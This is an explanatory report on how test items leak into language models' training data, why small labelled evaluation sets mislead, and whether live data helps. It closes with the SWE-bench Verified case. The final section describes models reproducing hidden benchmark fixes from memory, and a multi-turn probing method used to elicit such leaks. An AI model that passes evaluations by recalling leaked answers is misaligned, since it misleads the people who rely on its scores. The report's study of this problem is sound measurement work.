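# Contamination and narrow sampling in small labelled evaluation sets for language models, and the case for evaluating on live data

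## Evaluation sets and the argument for live data

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test questions, called items, that developers use to score a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. People attach a label to each item, in the simplest case the right answer, and the score is the share of items on which the model's reply passes a check against the label. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks and notes that others call it a benchmark. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union.

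For a multiple-choice question, the label is the letter of the correct answer. For an open question, it is often a rubric, a list of points that earn or lose marks, which a person or a second language model has to apply. For a customer-service test, it can be the state of a database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a model serve a simulated customer, then compares the company's database with the state a correct agent would have left it in.

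Benchmark makers usually take items from whatever sources are available. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 43.3% used new items written by hand, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. The shares overlap because most benchmarks mix their sources. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any part of the set, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

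### Why sets for medicine, law and customer service are small

Large evaluation sets exist in specialist fields where the answers are already available. LawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, has more than 90,000 items. But Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLawBench*, object that many legal sets consist of exam questions or deliberately simplified tasks, while real clients tell vague stories and leave out facts that hurt them. Their own set imitates such clients, and its 850 questions required legal experts to write about 12,500 rubric entries.

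Medical evaluation sets show the same trade-off between size and realism. HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians' questions, has 525 cases, each with its own rubric from physicians, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist a question. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks in several rounds. To protect the real patients' privacy, the team also shifted dates and altered demographic details and clinical values, and then had to check that the cases still made medical sense. The small size of these sets is more a matter of budget than of necessity, since the original HealthBench has 5,000 conversations with physician-designed rubrics.

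In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys assess model-written work on 30 legal tasks. They valued the attorneys' time at about $48,500, an imputed figure because much of the work was unpaid. That is some $1,600 a task, but it covers around 3,000 separate judgments, far more than one verdict per task would need. The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 that former lawyers at large firms wrote for the legal software company Harvey. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) budgets less for each item, with half an hour to an hour of expert time per prompt, or 125 to 250 hours for a first set of 250 prompts. In customer service, τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026).

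### What people infer from a score

Few people who read a benchmark score care about the test items themselves. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, describes an audience that ranges from developers and deployers to procurement staff. It recommends automated benchmarks especially to organisations short of time or expertise. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act also gives benchmarks a part in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

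Suppose an insurer wants to put a support assistant on its website. Staff write 200 questions about cover and claims, each with its correct answer. The assistant answers 180 correctly, a score of 90%. What can the insurer conclude from this score?

The result can be read narrowly, as the assistant's accuracy on these 200 questions, or more widely, as an estimate that the assistant would get about nine in ten right on any questions of the sort that staff write. NIST's *New Report*, of February 2026, calls these two quantities "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and warns that evaluators often fail to make clear which one they are estimating. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

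But the insurer wants to know how often the assistant will answer customers correctly. The target distribution is the mix of inputs a model receives in the use being evaluated. Here it consists of whatever customers will type, including messages that leave out the policy number or ask two things at once. The insurer cannot calculate the assistant's accuracy on customers' messages from the 200 results on staff questions, because those results contain no information about how the two kinds of input differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that tests for customer-facing applications should be designed to approximate real usage in prompt format, interaction style and task complexity.

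A model's score may also reflect test material in its training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares model scores with those of two students who both get 92% in the same exam. The students can be told apart only by how the examiner designed the exam and what the examiner discloses. The problem is worse with models because outsiders cannot inspect their training data.

### The argument of Jain and colleagues

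Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation of Large Language Models*, put these worries together and proposed a way round them. Laid out as premises, their argument is as follows:

1. Labelled evaluation sets leak into the data on which developers train models.
2. The items in such sets come from a narrow and simplified distribution.
3. The scores therefore mislead about how a model behaves in deployment.
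4. Data from real use has neither fault.
5. Evaluators can measure behaviour on that data without new labels.

"Data from real use" means inputs that people sent to a model for their own purposes, whether stored or arriving now. Live data is the subset that an evaluator observes, as it arrives or shortly afterwards, from the system they are evaluating.

Jain and colleagues support the first premise by noting that much evaluation data is on public sites such as GitHub, where the bots that gather training text can reach it, and that developers do not reliably remove it from that text. For the second, they argue that because curation is expensive, even a big collection of tests has only a small dataset for each capability, drawn from one particular scenario, while companies deploy the model in much broader settings. The third premise is an inference from the first two, and the numbered version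 states it more strongly than they do. They write that leaks "can lead to misleading evaluations" and that the relevance of the scores to deployment "can be uncertain". The argument does not establish how often scores mislead or by how much, which are empirical questions.

The fourth premise combines two properties, being absent from the training data and resembling the target distribution, and data can have one without the other. Jain and colleagues suggest testing on novel text such as the latest news articles, which a finished model cannot have memorised, but news articles don't resemble what a customer would write to an insurer. A year-old log of customers' messages resembles the target distribution but may have entered someone's training data. Only live data plausibly has both properties. Jain and colleagues did not test whether it does; they ran their experiments on Wikipedia text,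 which allowed a comparison with existing human-labelled benchmarks.

The fifth premise rests on what may be called invariance tests, which change an input in a known way and measure how much the model's output changes. How useful they are depends on the behaviour being evaluated. The paper gives the example of a company that must make sure its client-facing chatbot does not use profanity. A word list is enough to check for that, whatever the client wrote. But checking an answer about whether a policy covers hail damage to a parked car requires a person or system that knows the correct answer.

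This may be why the conclusion is modest. Jain and colleagues say that their approach "complements current evaluation strategies that rely on labeled data". They do not propose abolishing labelled sets, and accepting all five premises does not require it. Without labels, evaluators may not be able to measure the behaviour that the deployer most needs to know about.

### Four sources of error

"The score misleads" can mean several things, and live data is a remedy for only some of them. It helps to split the error:

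score − true performance in deployment = contamination effect + distribution gap + labelling or grading error + sampling error

True performance in deployment is the share of replies that a faultless grader would pass, taken over the whole target distribution. The sum comes out exactly if one imagines five numbers for the same model:

- S, the score as reported;
- G, the score that the same replies would get from faultless labels and grading;
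- U, the faultlessly graded score on the same items if no information about them had reached the model;
- Q, the average of such scores over all items of that kind, of which the set is a sample;
- D, true performance in deployment.

Then S − D = (G − U) + (Q − D) + (S − G) + (U − Q), with the terms in the same order as in the verbal equation. This assumes that a leak of a few hundred items doesn't change the model's performance on everything else. The terms can also cancel. If a leak raised the insurer's score and a batch of wrong labels lowered it by the same amount, the 90% would look accurate by coincidence.

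The idea has a precedent in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They split the fall into an adaptivity gap (developers had tuned their models on the old test images), a distribution gap and sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error could explain about one point. Newer models lost less than older ones, even though their makers had the most opportunity to tune on the old images, so Recht and colleagues attributed most of the fall to the distribution gap, despite their care to avoid one. The split for language models also needs a term for grading, and its last comparison is with deployment instead of a second test set.

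**Contamination effect (G − U).** Contamination occurs when information about the test reaches the model and raises its score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. The most obvious route is copies of the test items in the training data. If the insurer's staff took their questions from a public help page, the assistant may reproduce the page's answers and still fail a customer who describes the same problem differently. Live data could remove most of this term, since a message a customer writes today cannot have been in the training data of a model finished last month. Some contamination may remain, because a customer can ask a question that thousands have asked before.

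The **distribution gap (Q − D)** is the difference between the model's true performance on the evaluation set's mix of inputs and its true performance on the target distribution. It can be positive, if staff write cleaner questions than customers do, or negative, if they seek out hard cases that customers seldom raise. A random sample of incoming messages has no such gap by construction for the users and period it comes from, but an insurer that has not yet launched its assistant has no messages to sample.

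**Labelling or grading error (S − G).** Labels are sometimes wrong, and graders sometimes misapply correct ones. *J-tau* (2026) reports that even after revision, τ-bench contains tasks that are unsolvable or lack a single correct outcome. In an illustrative calculation from *UniCode* (2025), a paper on testing programming ability, 6% of items are faulty, and a model that solves 80% of sound items passes half of the faulty ones. Its expected score is 0.94 × 80% + 0.06 × 50% = 78.2%, which is 1.8 points below its score on sound items, and adding more items of the same quality would not close that gap.

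Judges raise a similar problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined a 141-item safety test with three language models as judges, and traced 43.8% of the variance to differences between the judges. Adding items does not reduce that variance. The usual confidence intervals ignore it, so in Messing's simulations they contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. Live data does not remove grading error and could well increase it, because live data arrives without labels. The argument for live data therefore depends on the fifth premise here.

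**Sampling error (U − Q).** Another 200 questions from the same staff would have produced a somewhat different score by chance. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. If items are drawn independently, sampling error falls with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many items. A busy support line receives far more messages than a team could write questions, so live data could make sampling error very small if scoring is cheap. If a claims handler has to read and judge every reply, the insurer can afford to score only a few hundred, about as many as before.

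## What counts as contamination, and how a private set leaks

An older definition of contamination is based on exposure. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any exposure to benchmark data during training that distorts the results, and ranks exposure in four levels of severity. At the mildest level, the model has seen text on the same topic as the test or from the same source. At the second, it has seen facts about the test, such as how often each label occurs. At the third, it has seen the questions without their labels, and at the most severe, it has seen the questions and labels together.

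The mild end is a problem for this definition because any useful model will have been trained on a lot of text about the topic of its test. *Benchmark Contamination*, a taxonomy from August 2026, therefore keeps to the narrower sense given in the previous section and ties it to the evaluator's claim. Contamination in this sense requires that the model reached the score "by a route other than the capability claimed".

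Suppose the insurer claims that its assistant can work out from the wording of a policy whether it covers a given loss. If the assistant scores 90% because it has memorised the answers to the 200 staff questions, the score is contaminated. But if the insurer claims only that the assistant knows the company's policies, having read them is not contamination, because that is how the assistant is supposed to succeed.

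With this flexibility, an evaluator who discovers a leak could defend the score by narrowing the claim, so evaluators need to record the claim before anyone sees the result. Exposure is also easier to check, at least for the few models with public training data, because evaluators don't first have to agree on what the test measures.

### Five types, and the remedy each survives

*Benchmark Contamination* sorts leaks by when the information arrived and, if it arrived in training, by what it was about. It orders the types so that the usual remedy for each one does not remove the next.

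In direct contamination, the training data contains the test items themselves, word for word, in paraphrase or in translation. This typically happens because a crawler has copied a public benchmark. The usual remedy is to hold the set out, which means keeping it private, and this works as long as the set stays private.

Even if the items in a private set never leak, the set can have derivative contamination, meaning that the training data includes the documents people used to write the items. For example, if a private set of genetics questions draws on published case reports, the model can recall a report without ever having seen the question. Evaluators can reduce this risk by tracking whether each source is public and by writing questions whose answers no single source states.

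Checking sources does not prevent temporal contamination. For example, a question might present the early evidence on a disease and ask which gene will turn out to cause it. Even if all the sources predate the discovery and none contains the answer, a model whose training data extends past the discovery can reproduce the answer from that data. Evaluators can avoid this by asking about matters that were still unsettled at the model's training cutoff, though they usually have to rely on the developer's stated date.

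A question written after a model's training cutoff can still follow an old template, which the paper calls distributional contamination. In the paper's example, models that do well on newly written arithmetic word problems often fail once somebody changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. The remedy is to make such changes deliberately and report the scores on both the original and changed questions.

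The last type, acquired contamination, occurs when a model with tools finds answers during the test, for instance through a web search. Precautions with the training data cannot prevent it. It depends on the particular run, so a benchmark's author cannot rule it out for later users.

Keeping an evaluation set private therefore fully prevents only direct contamination. Even if the insurer keeps its 200 questions private, the assistant may have read the help pages behind them and been trained on thousands of questions of the same form. Privacy partly prevents acquired contamination, because a search engine cannot return questions that nobody has put online, but it can still return the documents staff used to write them.

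To test how reliably other people can apply these categories, two outside coders read system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluation reports, and recorded what each said about controls against the five types and about three other reporting matters. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight variables, with a median of 0.21. One coder recoded five documents and agreed with their own earlier codes at 0.84.

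The zero kappas overstate the disagreement about derivative and distributional contamination. The coders gave the same code 79% of the time, but almost every code was "absent", and agreement on that adds little to kappa. So the audit cannot show whether people agree when such controls are present. The disagreement about acquired contamination was real, and more than half of the remaining disputes were over whether the category applied to the evaluation at all. The coders were also judging what documents disclosed, and nobody has yet tested whether two people would put the same known leak under the same type. For now, the taxonomy is more useful as a checklist of things that can go wrong than as a way to count them.

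### Semantic duplicates

Paraphrased items are harder to classify. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example an exact duplicate if it contains a test item word for word, ignoring formatting. They call it a semantic duplicate if it poses the same problem in different words, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item. A training example that poses a more general problem also qualifies if the same method solves both.

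One of their examples comes from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems. The test item asks for a function that flattens a list containing other lists into one plain list. They found a similar function in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. Its notes describe the same input and output in different words. The code also differs, because the benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists still to be opened, while the training example calls itself on each inner list. A search for shared strings of words would find little, but a model that has learned the training example can solve the test item.

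Similar wording isn't enough to make two items duplicates. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) compares the instructions "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb". They differ by one word, but one program has to recognise a number and the other a part of speech. A similar topic isn't enough either. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the non-duplicate texts closest to the test items, its scores did not improve appreciably, whereas training on duplicates often raised them, by amounts that the next section reports.

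Semantic duplicates can fall under two of the five types of contamination, direct and distributional. *Benchmark Contamination* classes an exposure as direct if holding the benchmark out would have prevented it. A reworded copy of a leaked item meets that test. But programmers who have never heard of MBPP also write list-flattening functions, and keeping the benchmark secret would not have kept their code out of the training data. Those duplicates fit better under distributional contamination. The paper uses both categories, listing the work on semantic duplicates under the distributional type and reformulated items under the direct one. The two placements are consistent if the type depends on where the text came from, though this often can't be determined from the text alone.

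### How a private set gets out

The simplest way for a private set to leak is for someone to publish it, and a published set is hard to withdraw. Matton and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for each problem in HumanEval, a popular set of Python exercises. The median problem appeared 99 times and the rarest 43 times. A developer who excludes the original repository from its training data still has to find dozens of copies of each problem, some of them altered.

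Copies of a test set can end up in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to chat. It reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved the HumanEval problem it was given, then wrote out the next problems in the test set, in order, with their reference solutions and even a typo, "examble". This method recovered 96% of the problems from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and 9% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

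Some benchmark makers release their items only to people who request access. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) warn that such sets can still reach training data through collections that absorb other datasets, or through models trained on another model's output. They give no count of such cases. They also point out that keeping a set fully private makes the results harder for outsiders to verify.

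A set can be exposed before anyone publishes it if its questions were written from public documents. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MultiCoNER 2, which tests whether a model can pick out names in a text and was built from Wikipedia links. In Wikipedia's markup, a link already shows where a name begins and ends, so a model that has read those pages with their markup has seen part of the label.

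The labelling instructions for annotators can also leak. They are often public even when the dataset requires a paid licence, and more detailed instructions contain more worked examples. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a claims manual on its website that explains how staff decide borderline cases.

**Queries to a hosted model.** Testing a model on another company's servers means sending that company the questions. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) surveyed research from ChatGPT's first year and found 212 relevant papers that evaluated OpenAI's models. In 90 of these, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what users typed. The survey found no sign that any of them had opted out. They had sent about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and for just over half of those datasets they had sent more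 than 95% of the data.

Some of those datasets were exams that the researchers had written themselves, in fields such as medicine and law, and had not always published. If an exam was unpublished, OpenAI may have been the only party besides the researchers with a copy. This is evidence that the datasets were exposed to OpenAI, but the survey could not establish whether OpenAI trained on any particular one, or whether doing so raised a score.

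A private test set can leak even if the tester sends a provider only the questions. Matton and colleagues point out that a provider can sample real conversations and have people write good replies to them, which puts the test questions into the training data with labels the tester never sent. A filter that looks for the published version may miss these questions because they arrive wrapped in instructions or slightly reworded. Matton and colleagues also gave a commercial system deliberately incomplete HumanEval prompts and got back the exact reference solution. This is good evidence that the benchmark leaked, but it cannot show that user queries were the route, because there are so many public copies of HumanEval.

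Current terms make this leak avoidable, with some care. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as updated in March 2026, ChatGPT conversations may be used for training unless the user opts out. Inputs sent through the API, which developers use to connect their own software, are not used for training by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets the same default for its commercial products, except for chats that users send in through the feedback buttons. The May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allowed Google to use data from unpaid use, but not paid use, to improve its products.

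An insurer with a commercial contract can still leak its test set into training data if one employee tries the questions on a personal account or gives wrong answers a thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, organisations that agree to share their evaluation data get up to seven free evaluation runs a week as an incentive, and the shared data will help to inform future training. This sharing is off by default. Ordinary customers' messages can enter training data through the same channels, which matters for the argument for live data.

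**Synthetic training data.** Developers now use models to write much of the data they train other models on. In programming, a typical pipeline collects prompts, has an existing model write solutions, and keeps the solutions that pass tests. Benchmark items can enter this data if someone uses them as examples of the kind of problem to generate. They can also enter through the existing model if it was trained on them, a concern Sainz and colleagues raised about small open models that imitate a closed one.

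Overlap can arise without a leak. Matton and colleagues found many close matches to HumanEval in *evol-instruct*, a synthetic collection of 110,000 programming prompts. They suggest there may be only so many short, self-contained programming problems, and that a collection this large covers most of them. They could not determine whether this or a leak caused the matches. Their own 161 new problems, harder but in much the same format, matched the synthetic data less closely.

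**Test items as examples in a prompt.** Evaluators often show a model a few solved questions before the one it has to answer. If they take these from the test set, they send the provider both the questions and the labels. Balloccu and colleagues consider this the worst case and found it in several papers. The insurer could also contaminate its own test this way. A developer who sees the assistant fail 20 of the staff questions might paste them, with the right answers, into the assistant's standing instructions. If those questions stay in the test, the next score will rise even if the assistant is no better with customers.

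Using a set repeatedly can leak information even if no item ever enters a prompt or a training file. Suppose the developer tries 30 versions of the assistant on the 200 questions and keeps the best. Part of that version's lead will come from luck on those particular questions. Matton and colleagues count this as a form of contamination and compare it to p-hacking, where a researcher reruns an analysis until the result looks significant. This effect also resembles the adaptivity gap that Recht and colleagues looked for in image recognition. None of the five types clearly covers it, because the information leaks through the developer's choice of version.

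### Hard cases

The questions in the private clinical set were written from published case reports. Each describes a patient's symptoms and genetic findings and asks which gene is responsible, and none leaves the laboratory. *Benchmark Contamination* regards such a set as contaminated from its creation, which seems too hasty by the paper's own definition. If the laboratory claims that the model can match a patient to the published literature, recalling the report is the ability it wants to measure. If it claims that the model can reason its way to a diagnosis in a new patient, recall lets the model answer without that reasoning, and recall won't work in the clinic, where the next patient has no published report.

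Even under the stronger claim, a report's presence on the web does not prove that the model remembers it. The laboratory knows it has not excluded derivative contamination, but it doesn't know how many of its questions are affected. The sample disclosure form in *Benchmark Contamination* sensibly marks derivative contamination as "not controlled" in a case like this. A set built from patient records instead of published reports, such as PhysicianBench, largely avoids this problem.

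It is harder to decide whether a model's training counts as contamination when it includes thousands of past law exams but no questions from the test. This would not be a leak under the definitions in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which uses "benchleaking" only when test examples enter training, and "benchmaxxing" for optimising towards a benchmark without them, for example by training on similar questions. In *Benchmark Contamination* it may still count as distributional contamination, depending on whether the practice taught the model law or a way to answer the questions without it. The practice is legitimate preparation, as it would be for a student, if the developer claims that the model can pass exams of this kind. But if the developer claims that the model can analyse an unfamiliar dispute, the score may be misleading, because some of it may come from knowing how examiners phrase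 a question when the answer is negligence.

Changing the names and amounts in the exam questions gives some evidence of whether the model relied on a familiar pattern. A sharp drop in its score suggests that it did, while a steady score gives no sign of it. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a more basic objection, that developers may reasonably try to train on every common task, so that little of what users ask is new to the model. If a deployer's customers keep asking the same few things, the model may only need to be familiar with the pattern.

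In the sum from the previous section, this kind of advantage would count toward the distribution gap rather than the contamination effect, because it raises the score on all questions of that format, including those that nobody sampled. It still differs from narrow sampling, which is a fault in the choice of questions and would exist even if the model had never seen an exam.

Some test questions cover facts that any competent expert would also have read. A pharmacist knows the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller from a reference book, and a model may know it from the same book. This could count as contamination under the mildest level of Xu and colleagues' definition, because the training text and the test share a source. It doesn't count under the relative definition, so long as the test claims to measure pharmaceutical knowledge, but it would if the model had learned only that the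 answer to this particular multiple-choice question is C. A model that has memorised only the letter can't apply the dose, as a pharmacist can, when a patient describes three different products they have been taking.

Whether having read the answer counts as contamination depends on what the question is meant to test. "Which gene causes this disease?" is a fair question for a model that has read the discovery paper, if the evaluator wants to know whether the model is up to date. But having read the paper contaminates the score if the model is meant to predict the gene from the evidence available before the discovery.

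## How far contamination raises scores, and whether it can be detected

Suppose a search of the assistant's training data finds 60 of the insurer's 200 questions, along with their answers. The assistant got 59 of these right (98.3%) and 121 of the other 140 (86.4%), for a total of 180 and a score of 90%. If it had done only as well on the leaked questions as on the others, it would have got about 52 of them right and scored 86.4% overall, so by this estimate the leak added 3.6 points.

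That figure assumes that the leaked questions were no easier than the rest, but they may well have been easier. Staff could have taken them from the public help pages, which cover what customers ask most often, and the assistant might have got 57 of them right without the leak. In that case, the leak added two correct answers, or 1 point.

The figure also assumes that the leak didn't help with the other 140 questions, but learning 60 answers may have taught the assistant how the staff phrase questions and which replies they accept. If it would otherwise have scored 80% on both groups, the leak added 10 points. The insurer's results fit all three figures, and chance adds further uncertainty in groups this small. Choosing between them requires results for the same questions with and without the leak, which only someone who controls the training can get.

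### Experiments that control the leak

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison of this kind. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a gap to fill and four candidate values. The correct value depends on an entry in a made-up private registry, so a model without that entry can only guess. For each model and type of task, Singh then trained two adapters (small sets of added weights), adapter A on the entries for half the tasks and adapter B on the entries for the other half.

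Every task therefore has one result from an adapter that learned its entry and one from an adapter that did not. Comparing these results controls for task difficulty, because the tasks are the same, and for the amount of training, because both adapters were trained equally.

Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models (Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B) and two types of task (database queries and Python functions). The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he also changed the names of the tables and fields.

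These figures can't be subtracted from a real benchmark score to correct for contamination. Without exposure the models scored about 25%, which is chance with four options, so the whole gain came from recalling arbitrary facts. On an ordinary test, a model would get many of the leaked questions right anyway, and the leak would add nothing on those. A real leak might also teach more than an arbitrary value, such as a method that works on other questions. The amount of exposure was artificial too, with each training record appearing 32 times. Singh used different adapter scales for the four combinations of model and task, and trained only one pair of adapters for each, so another run could give gains of a different size. The experiment does show that a leak can raise a score, and that rewording the questions doesn't necessarily remove the gain.

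Spiesberger and colleagues first measured how common semantic duplicates of real benchmark problems are. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. For a typical MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts.

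They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The results varied widely:

- On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Exact copies and rewritten puzzles worked equally well.
- On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy from 46% to 63% on the half they came from and hardly at all on the other half. Semantic duplicates raised both halves, to about 55% and 54%.
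- On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

A further experiment used the natural rate of duplication, with four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR puzzles in a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than the same models trained without duplicates. This is the best available estimate of how much accidental duplication can raise scores, but the rate came from MBPP. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR puzzles, so the team had to write them. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse, falling from 57% to 51% on those puzzles between the fifth and tenth passes.

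Spiesberger and colleagues call these gains shallow because they mostly did not carry over to related tests. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gains. For MuSR, the related test was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, against about 24% for guessing, and a model that can hardly do a test may not show an improvement on it. For MBPP, the related test was HumanEval, where the model had room to improve. Semantic duplicates raised its HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program than a shallow gain.

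In the four-part sum from the first section, the gain on the unseen half counts towards the distribution gap, as does the benefit of training on past exams. The gain also contradicts the sum's simplifying assumption that a leak leaves performance on everything else unchanged. The insurer's second problem is therefore that the 140 unleaked questions may not be a clean baseline.

### How many copies it takes, and when models forget them

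The size of the effect also depends on how often the test appears in training. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Models must write out a full solution to each problem rather than choose from listed answers. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but scores rose steeply at around 100 copies.

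These gains came entirely from recitation, since the scores fell back to roughly zero when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Long solutions were harder to recite than short ones. Sampling with more randomness also made recitation harder, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

This seems to contradict the two earlier experiments, in which gains survived rewording. The most likely explanation is that the models differed in ability. The largest model here had 344 million parameters and could solve practically none of the problems without a leak, so it had no skill for the leaked solutions to build on, whereas Olmo 3 could already solve two thirds of the MuSR puzzles. So if the insurer reworded its questions and a capable model's score didn't drop, the model could still be contaminated.

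The effect of a leak early in training can also fade. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into pretraining data and kept other questions out for comparison. They measured training length in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (word pieces) per model parameter. When training lasted one Chinchilla amount, even a small leak raised scores. A model with 774 million parameters scored 49% on clean questions and 65% on questions that had appeared four times.

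In another run they inserted the questions between the first and second multiple, then trained on fresh text for five more multiples. By the end, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on clean ones. The pattern was similar in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Four copies of each question raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Many recent models are trained for far more than one multiple (Llama 3 70B, for example, for more than ten), so an early leak of a few copies may have no effect on their final scores.

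Forgetting depends on new material, however. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage on leaked questions settled above zero. Copies spread evenly through training had more effect than copies bunched at either end. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread copies evenly through the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which ran for about seven multiples. Four copies of a question gave an advantage of about 1 point, and 144 copies gave 19. The effect grew with model size.

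For a benchmark question with a handful of copies on the web, this suggests an effect of about a point or none. The effect could be closer to the upper figure for the median HumanEval problem, which has 99 copies on GitHub alone. These results all concern pretraining, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues added their duplicates during fine-tuning, after which a model may see little new text. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that leaks during fine-tuning raised one model's scores by an average of 8.8 points across six benchmarks. Further training weakened the detectors' signal but left most of the gain.

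A private set is more likely to leak into the data used late in training than into the data used early. If the insurer's questions reach a provider through a feedback button or a sample of user conversations, they will probably end up in the fine-tuning data, perhaps with good answers attached. There might be only one or two copies of each question, which would limit the damage, but the insurer cannot assume the model will forget them.

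### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a leading benchmark failing this way. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests, which check that the bug is fixed and that everything else still works.

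Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were faulty, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three people looking at each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable, human-validated subset. Scores on this subset became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Engineers re-examined the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

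In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. In one, the fix has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't requested in the report. The remaining seven had assorted problems.

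The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with. But the 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, not far above the best models' scores at the time.

Some models had inside knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these, a task on the Django software, requires a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added in about Django 4.1. Knowing Django's release history is a legitimate programming skill, but here it revealed what the hidden tests would check.

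To look for leaks more systematically, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models over as many as 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had access to the official solution, so a separate check made sure its prompts had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix from a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the exact code change from the task's ID alone.

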